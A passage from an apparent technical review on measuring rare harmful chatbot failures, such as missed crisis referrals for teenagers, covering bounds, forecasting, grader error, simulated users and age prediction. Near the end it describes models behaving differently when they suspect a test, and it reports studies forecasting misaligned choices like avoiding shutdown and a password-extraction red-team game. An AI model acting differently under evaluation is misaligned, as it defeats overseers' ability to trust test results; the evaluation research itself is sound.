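The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α determines whether underestimates or overestimates get the larger penalty. When α is 1.5, a tenfold error gets about the same penalty in either direction, but when α is 2, a tenfold underestimate gets nearly five times the penalty of a tenfold overestimate.

Researchers tested the rule on very small models. The event they studied was the model's most likely next word being a particular target, and its rates, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, had been measured with 4.3 billion runs. Two methods searched for inputs that triggered the event and reweighted them. For the rarest events, they often found no such inputs and so estimated the rate as zero.

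Among the others, the best method depended on α. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method was best for two of the three models and roughly tied for best on the third. At α = 2, an older method that tends to overestimate was best. A developer testing for missed suicide risk has good reason to penalise underestimates more heavily, but it should choose α before seeing which method performs best.

This kind of scoring shows which methods have worked on problems with known answers, but it can't show whether a method has missed something on a new problem, because calculating the penalty requires the true rate. Even the benchmark's true rates are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, giving a random error of almost 50%. Parulekar and Liu therefore treat their method's results as diagnostic evidence, not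 certified bounds on harmful behaviour.

### What a guaranteed lower bound can prove

Nazeri and colleagues found a way to calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer that doesn't depend on random sampling. A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch is a possible next word with a known probability. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The sum of the probabilities of the harmful answers found so far can't be higher than the true probability of a harmful answer, because any harmful answers not yet found would only add to it.

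The tree is far too large to search completely, so the program first follows branches that are fairly likely and where the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful answers. Poor guidance makes the bound lower than it could have been, but the bound is still correct. When a partial answer is already harmful, the program counts every continuation of it as harmful without searching that branch further.

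That shortcut works for answers that describe a suicide method, since nothing written later can undo the description. But the program would have to finish each answer before counting it as missing a referral, because the chatbot may still give a helpline number in the last line.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the small model Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. At a temperature of one, the search showed that the probability of a harmful answer was at least four in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget produced about 70 short answers and no failures, which gave an upper bound of about 5%. The upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower one, and the true probability could be anywhere between them. The grader only checked answers against a list of three ingredient names, so the guarantee covers how often those names appear, not how often an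 answer would help someone build a bomb.

A lower bound on the failure rate can prove that a system is unsafe. Suppose a certain prompt makes up 1% of teenagers' risky conversations, and a search shows the chatbot fails on it at least 5% of the time (both figures are invented). The chatbot then fails in at least one in 2,000 risky conversations, however well it handles the rest. That is above the hypothetical limit of one in 10,000, so the developer would have to fix the problem before claiming to meet the limit.

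A safety claim needs an upper bound, because a small lower bound may only mean that the search found little. To guarantee an upper bound of one in 10,000 from the tree, the program would have to find harmless answers with a combined probability of at least 99.99%. Even if a model gave each word of its most likely 100-word answer a probability of 90%, that answer would have a probability of only about one in 38,000. To support a claim about all risky conversations, the program would also have to repeat the search for every prompt users might send. A developer whose searches find no failures would therefore still need the roughly 30,000 clean random tests that the limit requires.

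## Can deployment failures be forecast from a small test?

A tester can forecast failures at a much larger scale by recording how close each prompt comes to producing one, provided that the riskiest prompts follow a regular pattern. Counting failures alone is less informative, because a small test may contain none. OpenAI, for example, simulates deployment to estimate how often its models behave in certain ways, but Eshra and colleagues note that such estimates lose resolution once the behaviour is rare enough.

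### Extending a line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test. Most of them worked at Anthropic. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in deployment, and estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A 1% chance of failure gives a score of −1.5, and a 50% chance gives 0.4.
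3. For each of the ten highest scores, take the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line through those ten points, so that the logarithm of the share is aψ + b.
5. Extend the line. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and the matching probability is p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, the line is straight for high enough scores. Jones and colleagues assume that pattern, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with longer training.

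In an invented case, a is −2 and b is −9. For 1,000 prompts, log n is 6.91, so Q is −(6.91 − 9)/(−2), or about −1.05, and p is about 6%. The same calculation for other numbers of prompts gives:

| Number of prompts | Forecast failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 41% |
| 100,000 | 75% |
| 1 million | 91% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would probably include none that produce harmful output even a tenth of the time, but the operator of a service that receives a million prompts should expect one that produces it nearly every time.

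A limit on the residual failure rate applies to the average prompt rather than the worst one, but the same line can be used to calculate that average. Here the average is about one failure in 4,000 answers, well above the hypothetical limit of one in 10,000 for a vulnerable teenager. The riskiest one in 1,000 prompts would produce more than three-quarters of those failures. A tester who tried 1,000 random prompts once each would have a 78% chance of seeing no failures.

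### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. The researchers then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic had made them from.

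For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives each method's average error as a factor, so "6-fold" means a typical forecast was six times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
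| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per prompt | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Many of the probabilities were so small that a 47-fold error made no practical difference. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* highlights that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value, but the share across all settings was 72%.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model. A real chatbot can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. Forecasts for the worst prompt were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. When no prompt in the test failed more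 than half the time but one in the larger set did, the method predicted that such a prompt would appear 75% of the time.

The second kind of behaviour was misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions under about 100,000 different standing instructions, most of them harmless, such as "assist with sales". Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts using the bell curve. These results are more relevant to ordinary users because nobody wrote the instructions to provoke a failure, although choosing between two options is very different from talking with someone in distress.

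To forecast missed crisis referrals, a tester would have to use the version of the method that samples many answers to each prompt and grades them, because no fixed sentence represents a missing referral. At 100 answers each, 1,000 prompts require 100,000 graded answers, more than three times the 30,000 tests without a failure that would show directly that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Grading 100 answers per prompt also can't distinguish a prompt that fails once in 1,000 times from one that fails once in a million.

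Jones and colleagues suggest that testers could use fewer samples by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the ten riskiest, or by using importance sampling to estimate each probability. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling and report that their estimates on one set of prompts accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on other prompts.

Another concern is that real deployments can be much larger than the sets used in these experiments, which were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. ChatGPT receives roughly 1.25 million messages with signs of suicidal thoughts in a day, which is about 1,250 times the size of a 1,000-prompt test. A year of such messages is roughly 450,000 times the size of that test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to such scales, but they haven't checked.

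### Why a forecast comes out too high or too low

The forecast of the worst prompt was too low only 34% of the time in the misuse experiments and 24% of the time for the misaligned actions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the forecasts tend to be too high and shows when they tend to be too low instead. It divides the forecast error into three parts.

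Part of the forecast error is noise from using only ten points. Even when the true pattern is straight, chance gaps between the highest scores tend to make the fitted line too shallow, so the forecast is too high, and more so the further the line is extended. In the invented case, a forecast for a million prompts from a test of 1,000 would typically be about 98% instead of 91%. This bias depends only on the forecasting method, so testers can correct it by adjusting where they plot the ten points.

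Curvature is another source of error. The forecast is too high if very risky prompts become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

The remaining part of the error appears when the larger set contains a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that is absent from the test. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary prompts and contain no information about the rare ones. This error always lowers the forecast. Fitting more points, using a different curve or correcting the forecast by its average past error can help with the other two parts, but none of these methods can measure the risk of a kind of prompt that the test doesn't include.

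Schwarzer and Niekum also checked the forecast on WildChat, a collection of more than a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. For 85,601 prompts labeled toxic in the collection, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

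For other measurements on the same collection, forecasts from 5,000 test prompts to 50,000 deployment prompts were instead too high on average. These measurements were reply length, toxicity, offensive opening words and how predictable the reply's wording was. For offensive opening words, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but clearly too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't treat the usual overestimate as a safety margin. An offensive first word is also a crude measure of harm, so these results are better evidence about the forecasting method than about how dangerous the models are.

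### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Since the forecast error depends partly on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a collection of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measured the forecast error, and adjusted the model to reduce it. Such training could reduce the error by making the model riskier. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk of failure.

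The first experiment was a game in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that a computer search had optimised to extract the password, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. Training reduced the typical forecast error from a factor of about 57 to about 1.8, and made the model far less likely to reveal the password. Training the model only to keep the password improved the forecasts much less.

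In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. The new method, training for accurate forecasts, reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, while ordinary training to perform well reduced it 15-fold. The new method did better only after the researchers also corrected each forecast using past errors, which raised the reduction to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

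In both experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum built the rare group themselves and trained on examples of it. Their first attempts on the WildChat prompts lowered the measured risk by dozens of orders of magnitude but broke the models, which answered most ordinary questions with strings of asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error about threefold on those prompts, and its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary questions normally. A developer that tried this with crisis responses would need to check separately that the chatbot still helped people, because a chatbot that no longer works can still have a very predictable failure rate.

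### Vulnerable users as the missing group

Schwarzer and Niekum did not study vulnerable users, so applying their analysis to such users is an inference. It is plausible because a small group of users may write about danger in ways that most people don't. Teenagers with eating disorders, for example, may use slang or ask about foods and weights in terms that seem harmless to anyone else. If the chatbot handles those prompts worse than others, they are the kind of rare, high-risk prompts that make a forecast too low.

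If a group sends a share ε of all prompts, a random test of m prompts contains none of them and a deployment of N prompts contains at least one with probability

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ].

As an invented example, suppose the group sends one in every 2,000 risky prompts, the test has 1,000 risky prompts and the deployment has a million. The test then has a 61% chance of including no prompts from the group. Suppose also that a is −2 for everyone, while b is −16 for ordinary users and −4 for the group. A tester whose sample included no prompts from the group would forecast that the worst of the million prompts fails about 5% of the time. But the deployment would include about 500 prompts from the group, and the worst of those would fail about 72% of the time.

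The average across all users would also hide the problem. About one in 27 answers to the group would be a failure, but the overall rate would be about one in 54,000, well below a limit of one in 10,000.

A slightly larger random test might not help. If it included one or two prompts from the group, the fitted line would change abruptly, and the forecast would depend on how many of those prompts the tester happened to draw. The test would need far more than 20,000 random prompts for all ten points to come from the group.

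Sampling by group takes far fewer prompts. The tester could deliberately collect 300 prompts from the group, whereas random sampling would take about 600,000 prompts to find that many. The tester would then fit a separate line to the 300 and forecast the worst of the 500 that the deployment will contain, which extends the line by less than a factor of two instead of a factor of 1,000. The forecast for the whole service is the highest of the group forecasts, and the overall failure rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by how many prompts each group sends.

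The prompts still have to resemble what the group sends. In the password game, when Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack, the typical forecast error before training rose from a factor of about 57 to more than 5,000. A set of polite, clearly worded disclosures written by staff could be just as misleading about real teenagers. Sampling by group also can't help with a group nobody has thought of, or a rare subgroup inside a known one.

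### A forecast is not a confidence bound

An upper confidence bound on the average failure rate, calculated from random tests, requires no assumption about which prompts are risky or how quickly risk falls off. It also allows for groups too small to appear in the sample. In the example above, if the tester never drew a prompt from the vulnerable group, the forecast of 5% for the worst prompt would be badly wrong, but the bound would still be correct because the group's failures add so little to the overall rate.

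An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time. Jones and colleagues give no margin of error for their forecasts and list this as future work. A tester could calculate one by refitting the line to random subsets of the test, but it would reflect only chance variation in the sample, not the possibility that the line bends beyond the test's range or that the test leaves out a group. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest adding a safety margin to an accurate forecast, but the developer would first need to know that forecasts for its model are accurate.

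Researchers can attach guarantees to some predictions about individual prompts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts a lower bound on how many answers to a prompt it will take to get an unsafe one. The true count should exceed this bound in a stated share of cases. Prompts with a low bound need stronger checks. However, the bound covers only repeated answers to one prompt, so it doesn't predict how the worst prompt will behave in a deployment a thousand times larger than the test.

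A high forecast can still be a good reason to delay a release. If the line suggests that one prompt in 100,000 will elicit harmful output most of the time, the developer can examine the ten riskiest test prompts, look for a common cause and fix it before anyone is hurt. A low forecast is much weaker evidence and can't replace the clean tests that each group's limit requires. Jones and colleagues also propose refitting the line after release as real prompts arrive. Each refit would shorten the extrapolation, and the developer could notice a sudden rise in the highest elicitation probability before failures become common.

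## Do test results hold for the real users?

Test results hold for real users only if the test conversations resemble theirs, the grader recognises failures, and the product detects when a user needs extra protection. An upper confidence bound accounts only for chance in which conversations the tester sampled. So 30,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in 10,000 only for conversations like those in the test, with the same grader and safeguards.

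In a 2026 statement about its new work with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Common Sense Media lists these gaps among its field's unsolved problems. It asks how anyone knows that a stand-in for a teenager behaves like a real one, and whether a grader might miss exactly what the chatbot misses. It says its own Youth AI Safety Institute runs into all of these problems.

### Who plays the user

Most large tests have a language model play the user, because testing with people is slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave their details at the start, showed little real frustration and rarely objected when the AI agent made a mistake, so the agent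 succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, people scored 92.7 and the best simulator scored 76.0. Models that were more capable in general were not reliably more realistic as users.

An overly agreeable simulated teenager could hide failures in the same way, although disclosing an eating disorder is very different from changing a flight. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations when a teenager accepts what it says and 10 in 10,000 when they argue, and that real teenagers argue in 40% of conversations but simulated ones in only 5% (all these figures are invented). The test would measure a failure rate of about 1.5 in 10,000 when the true rate is 4.6 in 10,000, and running more of the same tests would not correct the error.

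*SAFE-Teen* provides evidence that arguing with a chatbot does affect how often it fails. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which started from 106 clinician-written cases. The researchers ran each conversation up to a chosen point, copied it, and continued the copies with different replies from the simulated teenager. When the teenager pushed back on a limit the chatbot had set, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and they rose for more than 80% of the 18 chatbots. The comparison covers only conversations in which the chatbot had already set a limit.

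Clinicians can also write cases with details that a language model might leave out, such as which adults a teenager can safely turn to. They could adapt a real case, removing identifying details, or invent a plausible one. But clinicians mostly know young people who have reached treatment, and those who confide only in a chatbot may write differently. Reported incidents are another source of test cases. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) built a test from incidents and expert guidance, and found that Meta's Llama Guard classifiers did poorly at identifying unsafe prompts related to education.

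A tester can't correct for unrealistic simulated users with a fixed safety margin, because the error can go in either direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated shoppers overestimated an agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. The simulated users were also the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so tests may be least reliable for the groups that developers already understand least.

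### Checking whether simulated users are realistic

Researchers usually check realism by asking people to read the simulated conversations. Arif and colleagues had three people rate 100 messages from their simulated child. The raters judged 70% to be clearly child-like and 4% not child-like at all. *SAFE-Teen* used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to play its teenagers, chosen after a comparison in which clinicians didn't know which model had written what. The clinicians called Terra "very realistic" in seven of 12 ratings.

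A more demanding check is whether simulated users behave as instructed. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a level of suicide risk and one of three levels of openness about it. Clinicians then rated both from the conversations, without relying on the instructions. Their risk ratings matched the intended level 72% of the time, and were nearly always lower when they didn't match. Their openness ratings matched only 36.5% of the time, little better than the one-third expected from random guessing. A developer could therefore believe it had tested many users who only hint at suicide when it had tested few.

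A set of simulated conversations can misrepresent real users even if each conversation looks plausible. A thousand simulated teenagers might all write in the same style, and a person reading one conversation at a time wouldn't notice. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares whole collections of simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones from 16 areas of chatbot use, and finds that simulated users miss some behaviour specific to each area. Researchers can't easily make this comparison for children in crisis because they have few real conversations to use.

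### Role-players and real prompts

Human testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute pose as teenagers in the same product that teenagers use. Fowler describes one tester who posed as a 13-year-old on a new account and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. A real 13-year-old might have that conversation after months of daily use, and the product may treat a months-old account differently from a new one. Common Sense Media concedes that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product".

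Developers can reuse what real users have said instead of having someone play the user. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports tests of new voice models on recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and on spoken prompts that the company generated from its safety policies. OpenAI made both sets difficult on purpose, so neither shows how often harmful outputs occur in real use. The table compares the older voice model with its successor, GPT-Live-1, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

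| Topic | Real recordings, old → new | Generated prompts, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |

GPT-Live-1 was much better on all three topics when tested on the generated prompts, but on the real recordings it improved only on self-harm. Its score for emotional reliance fell on the recordings, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and include persistent attempts to steer the model. It warns that good results on generated prompts may not carry over to real use.

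Recordings of real conversations have limits too. People who agree to share their conversations may not be typical, and someone discussing suicide has good reason to refuse. Testers can use a recording to see how a new model answers the last message, but not what the user would have said next.

### Long conversations and finished products

Tests also tend to stop early. Conversations in *SAFE-Teen* lasted up to 20 exchanges, and Bentley and colleagues stopped theirs at 20 turns or 4,000 words so clinicians had time to read them. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for three hours could easily send and receive 100 messages. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that replies became more concerning as conversations went on, and *SAFE-Teen* cites research suggesting that models get worse at detecting suicidal thoughts as a conversation deepens. A failure rate measured over the first 20 exchanges may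 therefore understate the rate later in the conversation.

Many evaluations test the underlying model rather than the finished product. They send it messages through an API, a connection meant for other programs, because this is cheap and apps often block automated users. *SAFE-Teen* tested all 18 chatbots this way. Such tests can leave out the classifiers, crisis messages, memory, age checks and parental controls that a teenager's account would have.

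Testing a model without the rest of the product can make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's voice product, for example, can interrupt an unsafe answer, play a spoken safety message, show helplines on the screen or end the call. A tester who saw only the model's answer would count a failure that the product might have stopped. But testers can't assume that the finished product is safer than the model, because memory can make it less safe, as when stored personal details make a harmful request seem legitimate.

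According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026), OpenAI warns that changes to ChatGPT's parental controls may not take effect immediately, and that some apply only to new conversations. A tester who turns on a control and continues in the same chat may therefore be testing without that control in effect.

Software between the tester and the model can also ruin a test without anyone noticing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess children's ages from recordings. A faulty software library encoded the audio twice, so the model received an unreadable string of characters. It still gave confident answers, describing the voices of children aged 5 to 10 as mature. Its average guess was 36.8 years, when the children's average age was 7.4. The researchers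 spent months on other explanations before they inspected the data the library was sending.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader can make two kinds of error, and both matter more as failures become rarer. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the share of answers flagged is

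observed rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. A million answers then contain 100 failures. The grader flags 90 of them, along with about 1,000 acceptable answers. The observed failure rate is about 11 in 10,000, and about 92% of the flags are false.

A person can read the 1,090 flagged answers and discard the false alarms, which leaves 90 confirmed failures. But that person never sees the ten failures that the grader passed, and can't tell from the other 90 whether the grader missed ten or 1,000. To find out, someone has to read answers that the grader passed, and in this example only one in 100,000 of those is a failure. By the rule of three, they would have to read about 300,000 passed answers and find no failures to show that the share is no higher than that.

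Mixing known failures into the test and counting how many the grader catches takes less work. But this measures the grader's sensitivity only for the kinds of failure the testers thought to include. A grader might catch every description of a suicide method but pass kind, fluent answers that omit a crisis referral.

If the tester knows both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

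p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

But a tiny error in the specificity can make the estimate badly wrong. If the specificity were 99.92% instead of 99.9%, the same flags would imply a failure rate of 3.2 in 10,000, three times as high. If it were 99.89%, false alarms alone would produce more flags than the tester saw. Measuring the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points would take nearly 400,000 acceptable answers, so for very rare failures it makes more sense to have people review every flag and then correct for the sensitivity.

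### How well model graders agree with clinicians

Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations involving different levels of suicide risk. They rated five aspects, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77. Agreement between each of four model graders and the clinicians' majority verdict was between 0.77 and 0.82, so on this measure the models did about as well as another clinician.

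The graders did less well on the answers that matter most, agreeing in only 77% to 85% of cases where most clinicians thought the chatbot's behaviour had a high potential for harm. Agreement also seemed weaker when the simulated user disclosed less, although each comparison used few conversations. If that pattern is real, the graders are least reliable on the hints that chatbots also tend to miss. All the paper's authors and the clinicians work for Spring Health, which developed the test.

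False alarms were far more common than in the worked example. When an individual clinician judged the chatbot's behavior to be good or only slightly imperfect, GPT-4o rated the potential for harm as high about 6% of the time. Part of that 6% reflects disagreement among clinicians. But if one answer in 10,000 were a failure, a grader with that false-alarm rate and a sensitivity of 80% would raise about 750 false flags for each failure it caught.

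For replies to people with psychosis, agreement with human graders depended heavily on which AI model did the grading. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, developed seven yes-or-no questions with psychologists and psychiatrists, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion. Two people applied them to 64 replies and settled their disagreements. Agreement with their verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa (similar to alpha), was 0.75 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, so adding the two weaker graders didn't help.

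Running the same grader again helps even less. In Bentley and colleagues' study, each grader's agreement with its own earlier verdicts scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so a second run would probably repeat most of its mistakes. The researchers recommend pooling graders from different companies and not letting a model grade itself.

### When the product does not recognise the user

Many protections work only if the product knows that they are needed. Let q be the share of a group that the product recognises, p₁ the failure rate for those users and p₂ the rate for everyone else in the group. The group's failure rate is

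q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂.

In a hypothetical example, ChatGPT correctly identifies 95% of teenage users and fails them in one out of 10,000 risky conversations. It treats the other 5% as adults and fails them in one out of 100. The failure rate for all teenagers is then about 6 in 10,000, six times the limit of one in 10,000, and the unidentified 5% receive 84% of the failures. Even if the teen protections never failed, the overall rate would be 5 in 10,000. A developer that tested only accounts in teen mode would report a rate of one in 10,000.

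OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and patterns of use. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. When the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the teen protections. The prediction can change later, and an adult can remove the protections by verifying their age.

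Neither page gives an error rate. The best-known figure is that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. OpenAI may have improved the system since. If it failed to recognise 12% of teenagers, and we keep the same invented failure rates as before, the group's failure rate would be about 13 in 10,000.

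The teenagers the system misses are unlikely to be a random sample. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that young people learn to imitate adult language, and that a child who shares a device can inherit an adult's profile. A prediction can also take up to two weeks, so a teenager who opens an account during a crisis and gives a false age may get the adult version.

### Guessing age from text or voice

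A service without account data has to rely on the conversation to tell whether a user is a minor. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a system that looks for clues such as school timetables and parents' rules. It also checks that each clue is about the person writing, since an adult may be describing their child or remembering school. On 1,665 generated Chinese dialogues, half of them from minors, it recognised 90% of the minors, and 94% of the people it labelled as minors were minors. People also find the task hard. On 40 dialogues, most of them chosen to be difficult, 50 adult readers were right 73% of the time.

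The 94% figure would be lower on a service with fewer minors. The system wrongly labelled about 6% of the adults as minors, so if minors made up 10% of users, about 38% of the people it labelled as minors would be adults. The researchers made their adult examples deliberately confusing, so the error rate for ordinary adults may be lower. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the system on a real platform.

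Young children often talk to a chatbot instead of typing. Stewart and colleagues gave three general-purpose models recordings of children aged 11 or younger and asked whether each speaker was over 13. The models answered wrongly 2.5% to 42.5% of the time, depending on the model and the recordings. These models weren't built to check ages, and the results don't apply to ChatGPT's age-checking system, which uses account data.

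Such errors matter more when a child can repeat an age check, because one mistake is enough to pass. In one experiment with background noise, Gemini gave the wrong answer only 6.1% of the time, but across 27 queries about each child, it judged 68% of the children to be over 13 at least once. Stewart and colleagues reduced the error rate to below 3% in ten of 12 cases by accepting someone as over 13 only if the model also estimated their age as 13 or more. In the worst case, though, nearly a quarter of the children could still pass at least once.

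Published error rates also depend on what happens when a model refuses to guess whether a speaker is a child or an adult. On six-second clips, GPT-4o was wrong in 42.5% of the answers it gave. The error rate would be 14.7% if the product treated every speaker the model refused to classify as a child, and 80.1% if it treated them all as adults.

### The cost of checking everyone's age

Age prediction restricts some adults by mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have been put in teen mode and that some see having to prove their age as an invasion of privacy. Altman has said ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but the teen rules he announced restrict discussion of suicide even in creative writing, so a novelist in teen mode could lose legitimate help.

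Adults prove their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to a company called Persona. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once an adult has proved their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. An adult who objects to having their habits analysed can therefore avoid it only by giving another company a selfie or their ID. Biometric Update quotes Altman as calling ID checks a privacy compromise for adults but "a worthy tradeoff".

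Inferring age from conversations is intrusive in a different way, because the system searches for clues that users may not know they are giving. Zhang and colleagues warn that their system's results don't verify anyone's age. They think the results shouldn't automatically trigger serious consequences, and that people should be able to appeal.

A developer can reduce its dependence on age prediction by making the adult version safer. If the adult version failed unrecognised teenagers in 1 in 1,000 risky conversations instead of 1 in 100, the rate for all teenagers in the example would fall from about 6 to 1.5 in 10,000. Raising recognition from 95% to 99% would reduce it only to about 2 in 10,000. The safer adult version would also protect adults in crisis, whom an age check can't identify. But if it were made safer by refusing more often, it would impose some of the teen restrictions on everyone.

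A chatbot can recognise that a user is a teenager and still answer badly. In *SAFE-Teen*, giving the chatbot the user's age and an instruction to focus on safety cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the rate stayed at 52% when the simulated teenager gave only indirect signs of suicide risk. The chatbot also has to recognise the crisis, and the mixed-rate formula applies to that step too, with q as the share of crises it recognises.

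### Updates and models that recognise a test

A confidence bound applies only to the version tested. Common Sense Media says that a full assessment can take weeks and that the product may have changed by the time the results appear. Stewart and colleagues were still collecting data in May 2026 when OpenAI replaced one of the models they were testing, GPT-4o Audio Preview, with gpt-audio. The new model refused all 924 requests to say whether a speaker was over 13, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the recordings had reached it. A product that treated speakers as adults whenever the model refused would have let every child through without any error message.

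A developer needs to record which model, instructions, classifiers and software versions it tested, and to repeat the test when any of them changes. Even an unchanged product can become less safe if its users' prompts change. Teenagers invent new slang, and a viral challenge can make a rare kind of prompt common within days, so a bound on the harmful-output rate from spring tests may no longer hold in autumn.

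A test result can also be misleading from the start if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Models sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a conversation looks artificial. Simulated users may make a test easy to spot because they give too much information at once and, according to the clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study, tend to repeat themselves.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model fails in one out of 100,000 conversations that it treats as tests and in one out of 1,000 that it doesn't. It treats 99% of test conversations as tests, but never treats conversations with real users that way. It would have about a 55% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure, although its failure rate with real users would be ten times the limit of one in 10,000. Tests could also overstate the failure rate with real users, if a model failed more often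 when it treated the user as fictional.

Testers can compare conversations in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. A better check is to compare the test result with an audit of real conversations from the same version, as Stamatis and colleagues did for Ash. The audit should include a random sample of conversations that the safety classifiers passed. If the audit finds clearly more failures than the test predicted, the developer should stop relying on the test's bound, even before it knows whether the users, the grader or the model caused the difference.

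## What can be shown when a user keeps trying to defeat the safeguards?

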